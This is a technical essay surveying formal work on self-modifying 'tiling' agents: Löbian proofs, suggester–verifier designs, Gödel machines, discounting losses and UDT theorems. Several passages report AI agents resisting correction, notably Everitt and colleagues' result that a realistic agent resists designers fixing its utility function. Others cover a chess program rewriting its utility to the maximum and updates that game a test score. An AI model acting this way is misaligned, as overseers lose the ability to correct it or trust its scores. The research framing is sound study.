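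A(φ) means "φ is assertible", which again means that φ has a perfect justification. The system has the rule that φ implies A(φ), but no general rule for getting from A(φ) back to φ. It also proves that whatever it proves is assertible. This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because the agent can infer only A(φ) from the fact that φ is provable, whereas the soundness schema would let it infer φ.

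Aⁿ(φ) means that φ has n nested layers of assertibility, so A³(φ) means "it is assertible that it is assertible that φ is assertible". Weaver gives each agent a number, κ₁ for the parent, κ₂ for its successor, κ₃ for the next, and adds the axioms κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on. If Γ is the statement that the goal is achieved, the parent may take an action if it can prove that the action implies A^κ₁(Γ). The successor has to prove that its action implies A^κ₂(Γ), which has one fewer layer.

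Suppose κ₁ is 5 and κ₂ is 4. The parent knows that the successor will take some action b and that the system proves b → A⁴(Γ). Whatever the system proves is assertible, so b → A⁴(Γ) is assertible. The successor takes b, so the statement that it does is also assertible. Together, these make A⁴(Γ) assertible, which is what A⁵(Γ) means. The parent's criterion requires A⁵(Γ), so the parent may build the successor. The successor can approve a third agent in the same way.

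With ordinary numbers, this would end, since a parent with 5 layers would have a fifth descendant with none. But Weaver's axioms never give κ₁ a value. Any finite set of the axioms holds for ordinary numbers if κ₁ is large enough, and a proof can use only finitely many axioms, so they can't lead to a contradiction. All the axioms together hold only for "nonstandard" numbers, from which one can subtract 1 forever without reaching 0. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as a very large, unspecified number.

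The later criteria look stricter, because the system can infer A⁵(Γ) from A⁴(Γ) but has no rule for the reverse, and this matches the direction of the entailment premise. Weaver regards neighbouring criteria as effectively equivalent, since none of the numbers has a definite value. The arrangement gives the agents a weaker guarantee, because they conclude only that their goal is assertible to some depth, not that it will be achieved. Weaver proves that a system built on sound arithmetic never proves a false arithmetical sentence assertible, for any finite number of layers. His proof applies to the version without the extra numbers, and he assumes that a similar theorem holds for the full version.

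The parent relies on the shared symbol Γ in the last step, when it matches the successor's layers of assertibility to its own criterion. If the successor had a different goal, Γ′, the same steps would give the parent A⁵(Γ′). The parent could still finish if the system proved Γ′ → Γ, though this extends Weaver's argument. The implication would then be assertible, and Weaver's rules would let the parent apply it beneath all five layers to get A⁵(Γ).

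## The Fallenstein–Soares proof, where the goal is an expected-utility comparison

A goal predicate leaves no room for calculated risks. Suppose the successor can write to the registers only through a faulty keypad, which enters 2 and 6 correctly 99 times in 100 and otherwise enters wrong numbers. Using the keypad gains $9.80 on average. But nobody can prove that the result will be the null outcome or G, so the criterion of action forbids it. Fallenstein and Soares use a criterion that would allow it, because their agents compare expected utilities. (The keypad and the numerical examples of their conditions are additions to their paper.)

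### The suggester, the verifier and the fallback

Their agent makes one observation, o, and then takes one action, a. EU(o, a) is the expected utility of taking a after observing o, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the register example, losing $1,000 could count as 0 and gaining $20 as 1. Leaving the registers alone has an expected utility of about 0.98, and using the keypad has 0.99.

The agent also has a fallback policy, which assigns a default action f(o) to each observation. The suggester may offer some other action a, together with a proof in a theory T that

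EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o))

This inequality is the *target theorem*. If the verifier finds the proof valid, the agent takes a. If the proof fails or the suggester offers nothing, the agent takes the fallback action. If the fallback is to do nothing, the keypad passes because 0.99 is more than 0.98.

The agent only needs a definition of EU in the language of set theory. It never has to calculate EU, because a proof can sometimes show which of two values is larger without finding either.

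Fallenstein and Soares think formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world but a natural one for reasoning about the source code of an agent's later versions. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, describes a small working example, a program that can modify its own interpreter, the part that determines what code means. A proposer, which may be a language model, submits a change with a proof, and a small trusted gate checks the proof in Lean. The gate requires the changed interpreter to extend the old one without altering its existing results. It accepts a rule that makes the expression "(2 3 4)" multiply the three numbers, because 1 + 2 still equals 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result. Amin's gate compares a new interpreter with an old one, whereas Fallenstein and Soares's verifier compares an action with a fallback,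 but in both designs only the checker needs to be trustworthy.

### The seven conditions

In this model, an action determines both what the agent does in the world and what code it runs afterwards, so keeping the old code is as much a choice as replacing it. Fallenstein and Soares contrast this with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, which assumes that its future versions will maximize expected utility. The parent agent in their model has to prove that its successor will behave well.

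Let *build* be the action that leaves the successor in charge. The successor will make an observation o′ and take an action s(o′). Its own fallback action is f′(o′), and EU′(o′, a′) is the expected utility of taking a′ after observing o′. The parent must be able to prove two things about the environment. The first is:

(1) EU(o, build) = P′(∗) · EU′∗ + Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, s(o′))

P′(o′) is the probability that the successor observes o′, and Σ sums over all possible observations. The symbol ∗ stands for a breakdown of the boundary between agent and environment, as when a rock damages the Mars rover's computer and the rover no longer follows its program. P′(∗) is the probability of a breakdown, and EU′∗ is the expected utility if one happens. So the expected utility of building the successor is the probability-weighted average of the expected utilities of its actions and of a breakdown.

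(2) P′(∗) · EU′∗ + Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, f′(o′)) ≥ EU(o, f(o))

This means that building a successor that only used its fallback would be at least as good as using the parent's own fallback. For example, suppose the successor has a 10 per cent chance of breaking down, which would leave an expected utility of 0.2. Otherwise it makes the only possible observation, and its fallback is worth 0.5. The left side is then 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.47. The condition holds if the parent's fallback is worth 0.45 but fails if it is worth 0.5, in which case the parent cannot use this argument, however good the successor's suggester is.

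The parent needs a source for these probabilities. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues more generally that agents based on logical proof must assume a prior distribution over environments. If the true chance of a breakdown were 40 per cent, the left side would be only 0.38, so a parent that assumed 10 per cent could have a valid proof and still make things worse by building the successor.

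The third condition concerns the successor's behaviour:

(3) for every o′, EU′(o′, s(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′))

That is, the successor always does at least as well as its fallback. Together with (1) and (2), this gives the target theorem for *build*. Replacing each fallback action in (2) with the action the successor actually takes cannot lower the left side. By (1), the left side then equals EU(o, build).

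The remaining conditions serve to prove (3). The parent assumes the soundness schema for the successor's theory, T′:

(4) for every number n, □φ(n) → φ(n)

There are finitely many observations and actions, so the parent can number them and apply the schema to pairs:

(5) for every o′ and a′, □φ(o′, a′) → φ(o′, a′)

Here it takes φ(o′, a′) to be the statement that EU′ ranks a′ at or above the fallback. From the successor's code, it learns that the successor either has a proof or uses its fallback:

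(6) for every o′, □φ(o′, s(o′)) or s(o′) = f′(o′)

If the successor has a proof, (5) implies that its action is at least as good as the fallback. If it uses the fallback, the two actions are the same. In both cases:

(7) for every o′, EU′(o′, s(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′))

This is condition (3), which the parent has now proved, so it may build the successor. As before, a parent can use (4) if its theory is stronger than its successor's, such as T₁ when the successor uses T₀.

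### The two uses of EU′

The proof uses the goal in two places. In (1), and likewise in (2), EU′ measures how good the successor's actions are for the parent, since it determines what building the successor is worth. In (6), the successor's verifier checks EU′. Fallenstein and Soares use the same function in both places when they define the successor's policy, just as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff use the same G in both agents' criteria.

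The rest of the successor is unconstrained, so it can have a new suggester, fallback and theory. It even receives EU′, which evaluates actions one step later, rather than a copy of EU, which evaluates the parent's actions.

### A verifier that checks another function

Suppose now that the successor's verifier checks a different function, EU″, while the parent still values the successor's actions by EU′. Fallenstein and Soares do not consider this case, so the condition derived here extends their argument.

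Steps (4) to (7) still work, because the soundness schema covers statements about EU″ too. They lead to:

(7″) for every o′, EU″(o′, s(o′)) ≥ EU″(o′, f′(o′))

The parent now knows that the successor will do at least as well as its fallback by the successor's own standard. But (1) and (2) concern EU′, so the parent needs a further premise:

(K) for every o′ and a′, if EU″(o′, a′) ≥ EU″(o′, f′(o′)), then EU′(o′, a′) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′))

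Under this *ranking condition*, if EU″ ranks an action at or above the fallback, so does EU′. The condition plays the same role as the entailment premise (E), and the implication also goes from the successor's standard to the parent's.

Suppose a successor can make only one observation and cannot break down. It can use its fallback, take action a, or take action b. The parent's fallback is worth 0.5.

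| Function the verifier checks | Fallback | a | b | Does the parent build? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU′ itself | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | Yes |
| EU″, first version | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | Yes |
| EU″, second version | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | No |
| EU″, third version | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Yes |
| EU″, fourth version | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |

The first version gives a and b different values from EU′, but it still ranks a above the fallback and b below it. The verifier will therefore never accept b, and building is worth at least 0.5.

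The second version ranks b above the fallback. The successor may find a valid proof of this and choose b, which is worth only 0.4 to the parent. It may instead choose a, but a parent that knows only how the verifier works cannot tell which it will choose. The parent cannot prove that building the successor is worth at least 0.5, so it refuses to build it.

With the third version, the successor can only use its fallback. The parent may still build it, just as it may build a successor with an impossible goal.

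The fourth version resembles the utility function the chess program gave itself, which always returned the maximum score. It fails because "at or above" includes ties. If every action scores 1, b ties with the fallback, so the verifier accepts b.

In this design, the only thing that matters about a utility function is which actions it ranks below the fallback. The comparison turns the function into a yes-or-no test, much like a goal predicate. Even a successor with an exact copy of EU′ might choose an action worth 0.5 when one worth 0.7 was available. (An agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility relies on the rest of the ranking too.)

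Making b the successor's fallback would not fix the second version. No other action scores as high as 0.9, so the verifier would block everything else, and the ranking condition would hold. But condition (2) would fail, because the new fallback is worth 0.4 and the parent's is worth 0.5.

The ranking condition is sufficient for the proof, but it can be stricter than necessary. If the parent's fallback were worth only 0.4, a successor that chose b would do no worse than that fallback, and the parent could approve the second version. In general, the parent could find the worst action that the verifier might let through after each observation, average the values of these actions, and check that the result, with the allowance for breakdowns, is no lower than the value of its fallback. The ranking condition avoids this check, which requires the parent to examine the details of cases it would rather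 leave to the successor.

A test score can be an EU″ that violates the condition. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which the test has a time limit. With ten tasks, the first program solves all ten, but too slowly to score any points. Each update makes the program fast at one task and unable to do another. After five updates, the test score has risen from 0 to 5, while the true score, the number of tasks the program can solve without the time limit, has fallen from 10 to 5. If the fallback is to keep the current program, every update has a higher test score than the fallback but a lower true score. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the test with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss.

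### The same goal at every step, and a button nobody presses

If EU″ equals EU′, the ranking condition holds automatically, but the procrastination paradox shows that meeting this condition is not enough. The agent in the paradox wants someone to press a button, no matter when, and keeps finding good reasons to leave it to its later self. Fallenstein and Soares show how to formalize the agent's reasoning with their own proof.

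The agent can make only one observation, so it drops out of the notation. Pressing the button is worth 1, and it is also the fallback. If the agent waits, it will be in the same position a moment later with the same code, so

EU(wait) = EU(s)

where s is whatever the agent does next. The utility function never changes. Suppose that the agent also trusts its later self completely, so that its theory T includes the soundness schema for T's own proofs. It can then reason as follows.

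1. By design, either T proves that EU(s) ≥ EU(press), or s is the fallback, which is to press.
2. By the soundness schema, EU(s) ≥ EU(press) in both cases.
3. Pressing is worth 1, so EU(s) is at least 1.
4. Waiting is worth the same as s, so EU(wait) ≥ EU(press).

The last line is the target theorem for waiting. The suggester can offer to wait and supply this proof, and the verifier will accept it. The same thing can happen at every later moment, in which case nobody ever presses the button.

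If the agent always waits, then s is waiting, and the equation becomes EU(wait) = EU(wait), which any number satisfies. Each step's value depends only on the next step's, so nothing makes waiting really worth 1.

This argument relies on the agent's not caring about delay. Suppose that each moment of delay reduces the value by a tenth, so that EU(wait) = 0.9 · EU(s). The agent can then conclude only that waiting is worth at least 0.9, which is not enough to justify it. (Since T is inconsistent, it would still contain some proof in favour of waiting, but not this one.)

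Giving each agent a different theory does not avoid the problem if each agent still fully trusts the next one's theory. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if every theory in an endless series extends PA and proves the next one sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models. Such theories can be true only of number systems with extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary one.

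The button offers a way to see why, though this sketch is an addition. Call the theories V₀, V₁, V₂ and so on, and suppose that agent n presses the button at tick n unless Vₙ proves that a later agent will press it. Agent 1 will either press the button or have a proof in V₁ that a later agent will. V₀ proves that V₁ is sound, so it proves that in both cases someone will press the button after tick 0. Agent 0 therefore waits. Every later agent waits for the same reason, so each theory proves that someone will press the button, and nobody does. What the theories prove could be true only if someone pressed it at a tick that no ordinary count ever reaches. (To decide whether to press, these agents would have to search through infinitely many proofs, so no computer could run them.)

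*Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* discusses a similar "procrastinator paradox", with washing the dishes as its example. One way out is to assume that an action not performed now will never be performed. The paper applies this assumption to a sender that has to communicate one bit over an unreliable channel. The sender transmits unless it believes the receiver would learn the bit anyway. Under this assumption, it transmits in every round because it can't rule out that every earlier message was lost.

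If the agent applied the rule to the button, it would value waiting at 0 and press at once. But a parent that always followed the rule could never leave a job to its successor, which tiling agents are meant to do.

### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

The Gödel machine also relies on proofs about expected utility. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives the machine axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and its utility function. Before it rewrites itself, it has to prove that switching to the new program is better than continuing with the current one.

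A Gödel machine's new program may have a different utility function, but the machine must first prove that the change is an improvement by the old one. In a shorter paper with the same main title, Schmidhuber considers a machine that might adopt a "bogus" utility function with unfounded promises of big rewards. He replies that the proof requirement would prevent this. A Gödel machine and its successor therefore need not have the same goal. The parent needs a proof about how good the successor's actions will be by the parent's own standard, and the ranking condition is one way to get it.

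Fallenstein and Soares concluded that their proof does not carry over to Gödel machines. They describe a Gödel machine as a suggester–verifier agent whose fallback is to remain a Gödel machine. Like their own agents, it faces the Löbian obstacle if its successor would use the same theory.

Their other objection concerns the fallback, which is to continue as before. Suppose that a new program is provably worth 0.7 and that continuing is really worth 0.6. To justify the switch, the machine has to prove that continuing is worth less than 0.7. But it cannot rule out that its theory is inconsistent, in which case the verifier might accept any program and the suggester might offer the best one possible, worth 1. The machine therefore cannot prove that the new program is better than continuing.

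Schmidhuber also allows a relaxed version, in which the machine only has to prove that a change will not make things worse. This hardly helps here, because the machine still cannot prove that continuing is worth at most 0.7. It helps only if the new program is provably worth 1, because continuing can never be worth more than that.

Schmidhuber proves that every switch the machine makes is globally optimal, in the sense that it is better than waiting for a later switch. This does not remove the difficulty, because he assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent. He can do so as a mathematician reasoning from outside the machine, but the machine would have to prove it.

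The objection does not apply to every rewrite. Schmidhuber describes an environment in which the machine earns reward by repeatedly pressing a lever, but its initial program is running a long, unrewarded set-up phase. Suppose each tick of pressing earns a reward of 1 and 100 ticks remain. A program that starts pressing now will earn 100. If the machine continues as before for even one tick, it can earn at most 99, whatever it does later. It can prove this without establishing that its theory is consistent, because nothing it does later can recover the reward from the lost tick. The new program's actions are also fully specified, so the proof does not rely on any later reasoning.

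Recent systems named after the Gödel machine have mostly given up its proofs. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, find that practical systems use statistical estimates or benchmark scores to decide which changes to keep. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) presents a system whose goal changes. Its evaluators evolve together with the agents they score, and the objective stays fixed within each epoch but can change between epochs. A parent that worked by proof would have to establish something like the ranking condition at every such change. The system's designers accept a changing objective because it lets them improve agents at tasks such as writing papers, which a fixed benchmark cannot score directly.

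## Successors of agents that maximize expected utility

Agents that act only on proofs are limited by Löb's theorem, and they reject any successor whose goal they cannot connect to their own. An agent that weighs probabilities might avoid both problems. A small change in its successor's utility function might reduce expected utility only slightly, and the successor's other advantages could offset that loss. The assumption of a fixed goal would then be a by-product of requiring proof.

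### A threshold of $20

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff take a first step away from goal predicates with a criterion stated in money. Their agent still needs a proof, but it only has to prove that an action's expected utility is at least $20. (The arithmetic of changing utility functions that follows is an addition to their paper.)

Suppose a successor's utility function differs from its parent's by at most $0.50 on every outcome. If the two agents use the same probabilities, their expected utilities also differ by at most $0.50. A successor that kept the threshold of $20 could accept an action worth only $19.50 to its parent, so the parent should approve a successor only if its threshold is at least $20.50. Agent 1 then has to require $21 of agent 2, and so on. By agent 10, the threshold has to be $25 to guarantee the founder $20.

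The higher threshold makes agent 10 turn down useful work. A job worth $23 to the founder could be worth anything from $18 to $28 to agent 10, so agent 10 may refuse it. The founder can be sure that a job meets agent 10's threshold only if the job is worth at least $30 to the founder.

If the changes shrink quickly enough, however, one threshold can work for every generation. Suppose the first successor's function differs from its parent's by at most $0.50, the second's by $0.25, the third's by $0.125 and so on. The total change stays below $1, so a threshold of $21 is always enough. If the changes shrink more slowly, the required threshold can still grow without limit. For example, if the limit at the nth rewrite is $0.50 divided by n, the threshold needs to be about $27.20 after a million rewrites and keeps rising past any fixed amount.

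The founder's $20 is at risk only if some successor values an outcome more highly than its parent does. If none ever does, the threshold can stay at $20 forever, although later agents may find less and less worth doing. This matches the direction of the entailment premise, which allows a successor to be stricter than its parent but not laxer.

### When a new term changes a choice

An agent that maximizes expected utility takes the best action it can find, not just any action that meets a threshold. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff remark that any new term in a successor's utility function therefore makes the outcome worse by the parent's utility function once it changes the successor's choice.

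Suppose job A is worth $20 to the parent and job B is worth $19.90. The successor's function has an extra term that adds $0.20 to job B, so it chooses B and the parent loses $0.10. If the extra term were only $0.05, the successor would still choose A and the parent would lose nothing. A parent with a $19 threshold would accept either job, but a maximizing parent has a reason to leave the larger term out. Maximization therefore discourages barnacles, which the criterion of action allowed freely.

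The parent would still build the successor with the extra term if that successor also worked faster and earned $1 more per job, unless the parent could get the speed without the term. The loss is also limited. If the successor's utility function differs from the parent's by at most $0.50, the successor might undervalue the better job by $0.50 and overvalue the worse one by $0.50, so its choice can cost the parent up to $1. After ten generations of such changes, the functions could be $5 apart, and a single choice could cost the founder $10.

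A successor's utility function can differ from its parent's without changing the successor's choices. If the function doubles every value, or adds $5 to each, it ranks every action and gamble as before, so a maximizer chooses exactly as its parent would. The extra $5 could change what a threshold agent does, because a job worth $15 would now pass the threshold.

### Judging a change by the present utility function

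Which successor a maximizing agent chooses depends on the utility function it uses to judge them. Everitt and colleagues study an agent that chooses, at every step, both an action in the world and the policy or utility function of its next version. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, which the agent multiplies by a discount factor γ for every step of delay.

"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" defines three kinds of agent. A *hedonistic* agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its current utility function, but predicts it as if its current policy will keep choosing its actions, even if it changes its own code. A *realistic* agent also uses its current utility function, but correctly predicts that its new policy will choose its later actions.

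The chess program that could set its own utility to the maximum shows the difference. Suppose, using invented figures, that γ is 0.9 and the program gets 0.6 per step if it keeps playing properly. If it rewrites its utility function, it makes one good move, then plays carelessly and gets 0.1 per step.

| Kind of agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of rewriting it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
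| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps |

The hedonistic agent expects a utility of 1 at every step, which adds up to 10, the highest possible total. Everitt and colleagues prove that for such an agent, no policy beats one that always installs a utility function that always equals 1. They also prove that the ignorant agent is indifferent between modifications, so it may damage itself even though it has no incentive to.

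For realistic agents, a theorem shows that if the first policy is optimal, every action its later versions take is as good, by the *first* utility function, as the action the first policy would have taken. This holds for every optimal policy, even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily. An earlier result by Bill Hibbard showed only that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself, which is also true for ignorant agents.

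This theorem does not require later versions to have the same utility function. Everitt and colleagues point out that, at least when no further self-modification is possible, any policy is optimal for some function, namely one that gives full utility when the latest action is the one the policy prescribes. The chess program could therefore give its successor the goal of making whatever moves the old program would have made. This goal does not mention winning, but the successor would win just as often. (It would also be no better at chess, so a parent that wanted a cleverer successor would need some other goal for it.)

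The theorem also covers only situations that the agents' own actions can bring about. A chess-playing successor, for example, may have terrible plans for positions that its moves never lead to. The realistic agent preserves the quality of the actions its successors actually take, as judged by the agent's own utility function.

The agent therefore keeps judging outcomes by its first utility function even when that function is wrong. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct a badly specified utility function. An agent that is supposed to learn its values by updating the function will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. It may also stop exploring its environment, because exploration usually lowers expected utility. Their theorem does not rule out tampering with the chessboard program, since that changes what the agent perceives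 and not how it evaluates what it perceives.

### Agents that fall slightly short of the best choice

No real agent will always find the best action, so it matters whether a nearly perfect agent is nearly as safe. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, found that it may not be. They use the same model but let the agent's first choice fall short of the best one by up to ε in expected discounted utility. After t steps in which the agent may modify itself, it can be losing as much as

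min(ε / γ^(t − 1), 1 / (1 − γ))

compared with what its original policy would earn from then on. The second term is the highest total the agent could ever earn, so the agent can end up losing everything.

A loss of δ that starts at step t is discounted to γ^(t − 1) · δ at the first step. The agent can lose at most ε through its first choice, so δ can be as large as ε / γ^(t − 1), which grows exponentially with t.

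With γ = 0.9, the highest possible total is 10. Let ε be 0.01, a thousandth of that. The founder could then build a successor that works perfectly for 66 steps and does nothing useful afterward. The founder would calculate the loss as less than 0.01, because discounting shrinks the value of everything after step 66. Heavier discounting shortens the time the successor must work. With γ = 0.5 and ε again set to a thousandth of the highest possible total, it needs to work for only ten steps.

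Whether this is a problem depends on why the agent discounts. If its designers care that little about the distant future, they have lost almost nothing. Tětek and colleagues are more concerned about designers who care about the long run and add a discount only to make the calculations manageable. For these designers, a tiny error at the start can permit the complete loss of the goal later. A goal predicate such as "the registers are never wrong" avoids this problem because it gives a failure at step 67 the same weight as one at step 1.

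The limit also applies only on average. Suppose the first thing the agent sees has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a red light, and the successor does nothing useful from the second step onwards if it is. When that happens, the successor loses 9 out of 10, but its average loss is 0.009, which is within the allowance.

Agents that optimize perfectly but have slightly wrong information do better. Tětek and colleagues consider an agent whose utility function is off by up to ε at each step, and prove that it loses at most 2ε / (1 − γ) by the correct function. For an agent whose probabilities are off by up to ε, the limit is

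2 / (1 − γ) − 2 / (1 − γ(1 − ε))

Neither limit depends on t. The following table shows both limits for γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01 and a highest possible total of 10.

| What is imperfect | Step | Most the agent can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Its choice of action | 1 | 0.01 |
| Its choice of action | 23 | 0.10 |
| Its choice of action | 67 | 10 |
| Its utility function | Any | 0.2 |
| Its probabilities | Any | 1.65 |

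Like the last two agents, an agent that discounts too heavily makes mistakes by the correct standard, but the ability to modify itself does not make those mistakes worse.

The slightly wrong utility function does limited damage because a perfect optimizer does not let its successors act against it. They are guided by the same function, so the error stays the same size. In the $0.50 example, the errors added up because each generation introduced a new one. The two cases suggest that a chain of maximizing agents can tolerate a somewhat wrong goal, provided the goal does not keep changing.

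Tětek and colleagues describe worst cases and do not claim that every imperfect agent will deteriorate like this. They also assume the agent can make any modification at any time and that nobody corrects it. The exponential loss arises because they require the agent to be nearly optimal only at the first step. If every later version also had to come within ε of the best choice available to it, as measured by the founder's utility function, the loss could never exceed ε. But that requirement again makes the founder's function a fixed standard for every generation.

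### When the same utility function is not enough

Everitt and colleagues let the agent evaluate each possible policy completely, which the Vingean principle rules out. Demski and colleagues look for a theorem about an agent that knows how its later self makes decisions but not what that later self will decide. They use updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009.

One of their examples shows why the choice of decision theory matters. A perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, the agent would prefer to be an agent that pays on heads, since that is worth $45 on average. But an ordinary agent that has just seen heads has nothing to gain by paying, so it refuses.

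The agent's utility function is the amount of money it receives, both before and after the coin flip, but the earlier agent would still rewrite the later one if it could. A UDT agent has no need to, because it never updates on the result of the flip. It pays on "heads" because that response has the highest expected utility under its original probabilities.

UDT 1.1 chooses its whole policy at once, while UDT 1.0 chooses its response to each observation separately. UDT 1.0 therefore fits the Vingean principle better, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues imagine an agent that has to press a red or green button twice, with no memory of the first press. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other self will press red with probability above two-thirds, it does better to press red as well.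 It would then like to force its other self to press green, even though both selves again want the same thing.

A shared utility function is therefore not enough for tiling when agents maximize expected utility. To prove anything about UDT 1.0, Demski and colleagues have to assume that these coordination problems do not arise.

### The theorem for UDT 1.0

Their third theorem states that, under five assumptions, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself. The agent now observes o and may later observe o′. A self-modifying action m forces it to respond to o′ with r. Each such action has a counterpart, n, that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. For example, if m is a robot altering its circuits with a soldering iron, n is the robot pretending to do so.

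The first assumption, Limited Self-Modification, is that each modification forces exactly one response, which is not itself a modification. The other four justify steps in the proof. In the following table, E(u | ...) is the agent's expected utility if the statement after the bar is true, and "best" means the best action that doesn't modify the agent.

| Line | Quantity | Relation to the line before | Reason |
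|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E(u given m at o) | | |
| 2 | E(u given n at o and r at o′) | Equal | Fine-Grained Fairness: forcing a response is worth the same as giving it freely |
| 3 | E(u given the best action at o and r at o′) | At least as high | n is one of the available actions |
| 4 | E(u given the best pair of actions at o and o′) | At least as high | r is one of the available responses |
| 5 | E(u given the best action at o and, at o′, whatever belongs to the best pair) | At least as high | Faith in Joint Argmax |
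| 6 | E(u given the best action at o and, at o′, whatever maximizes u there) | Equal | Action Coordination |
| 7 | E(u given the best action at o) | Equal | Knowledge of Decision Procedure |

Line 7 is therefore at least as high as line 1, so the agent can do at least as well without modifying itself.

The agent knows less in line 5 than in line 4, where it has been told the best response to o′. In line 5, it knows only that its response will be the best one. Faith in Joint Argmax is the assumption that the agent expects to do as well in line 5 as in line 4. In mathematics, *argmax* means the option that gives the highest value.

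Action Coordination then rules out problems like that of the two buttons by assuming that the response that looks best at o′ by itself is also the one in the best pair. Finally, under Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is certain that its later self will choose whatever maximizes expected utility, so the condition in line 6 that supposes this adds nothing and can be dropped.

Demski and colleagues regard Faith in Joint Argmax as too strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and say it almost violates the Vingean principle. The agent also has to form expectations about its own expectations, which creates self-reference problems. They think future work could relax the limits on self-modification considerably but probably not remove them, because an agent that learns from experience can never see all the effects of a permanent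 change.

### A later self that maximizes another function

The same u appears in all seven lines. Demski and colleagues do not consider a later self with a different function, u′, so what follows extends their argument.

Suppose a robot can either solder a wire on Monday that will force it to write 2 and 6 in the registers on Tuesday, or only pretend to solder it. Under the robot's utility function u, writing 2 and 6 is worth $20 and leaving the registers alone is worth nothing. If the robot still maximizes u on Tuesday, it will write 2 and 6 without being forced, so soldering and pretending are both worth $20.

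Suppose the Tuesday self instead maximizes u′, which gives $1 for untouched registers and nothing for anything else. The Monday self knows this, and thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that the Tuesday self will write 2 and 6 by mistake. Lines 1 to 6 are still all worth $20. Line 6 hasn't changed because it is the value the robot would expect if its Tuesday self did whatever maximizes u. But line 7 is the value of pretending to solder and then leaving the Tuesday self to decide, which is now only $0.20. The last step fails because Knowledge of Decision Procedure is false, and the robot strictly prefers to solder the wire.

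The seven-line proof with G′ failed at the same point, so the two goals still have to be connected when probability replaces proof.

The goals do not have to be identical, however. Knowledge of Decision Procedure is about which action the later self will choose, and different functions can lead to the same choice. If u′ doubles every value in u and adds $5, the Tuesday self still writes 2 and 6, and the proof goes through. The agent needs to be certain that

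any response that maximizes expected u′ at o′ also maximizes expected u there.

This condition serves the same purpose as the ranking condition did for agents that compare each action with a fallback, but it applies only to the top of the ranking. A function that gives every outcome the value 1 fails both conditions because all outcomes tie.

If the agent expected its Tuesday self's choice to fall short of the best option by at most $1, whatever the agent did on Monday, it might prefer to modify itself. But doing so could gain it at most $1 in expected utility.

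The probabilities in the theorem are the agent's own beliefs. If the Monday self was wrongly certain that the Tuesday self would maximize u, all five assumptions could still hold as statements about its beliefs. It would then see no reason to solder the wire, expect $20 and get nothing. A proof-based parent could make the same mistake only if its axioms about the successor's design were false.

The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that wants to replace u with u′. A new utility function could change the agent's responses to many observations at once, and Limited Self-Modification allows only one response to change.

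### Learning to trust the later self

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* extends the theorem to agents that can make mistakes in reasoning. The original theorem in effect requires logical omniscience, so the agent must already know every consequence of its beliefs. The extension has no byline, but Eduard Kapelko probably wrote it. It is on the website of a doctoral student in mathematics called Ed, whose listed projects include a paper on "cyclic ablation", the 
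subject of Kapelko (2025), *Cyclic Ablation*. The extension cites a manuscript from September 2025, so it must be later than that.

Its first result allows Faith in Joint Argmax to be wrong by up to ε. The later steps don't enlarge this error, so the agent's preference for modifying itself is also at most ε. This bound is much better than the exponential loss that Tětek and colleagues found, but it only limits how much the agent now wants to change its later self and doesn't limit how badly the later self may eventually perform.

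The agent then reduces its errors by repeatedly making the same kind of decision, observing the rewards, and correcting its estimates. Under suitable conditions, the average error per round tends to zero, and so does the average preference for self-modification. The agent may still make infinitely many mistakes, as long as they become rare.

One remaining condition is that the agent's present action must not affect how likely it thinks each later response is. In the extension's example of a case that violates this condition, action A is worth 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the later response, and action B is worth 0.8 or 0.1. A is better for either response. But if the agent expects the bad response after A and the good one after B, it values A at 0.2 and B at 0.8, so it chooses B.

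An agent does not need this condition if it explores by trying every combination of actions infinitely often, but less and less frequently. Exploring this way never requires an irreversible modification, because Fine-Grained Fairness lets the agent test the modification's harmless double together with the response that the modification would have forced.

Exploration would be expensive with the registers, because each wrong setting costs $1,000. Suppose the agent explores in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and gets the numbers wrong each time. After 10,000 rounds it has lost $100,000, an average of $10 a round. After a million rounds the average has fallen to $1, but the total loss has grown to $1 million. The theorem's guarantee applies to the average, but the criterion of action was meant to prevent even one such loss.

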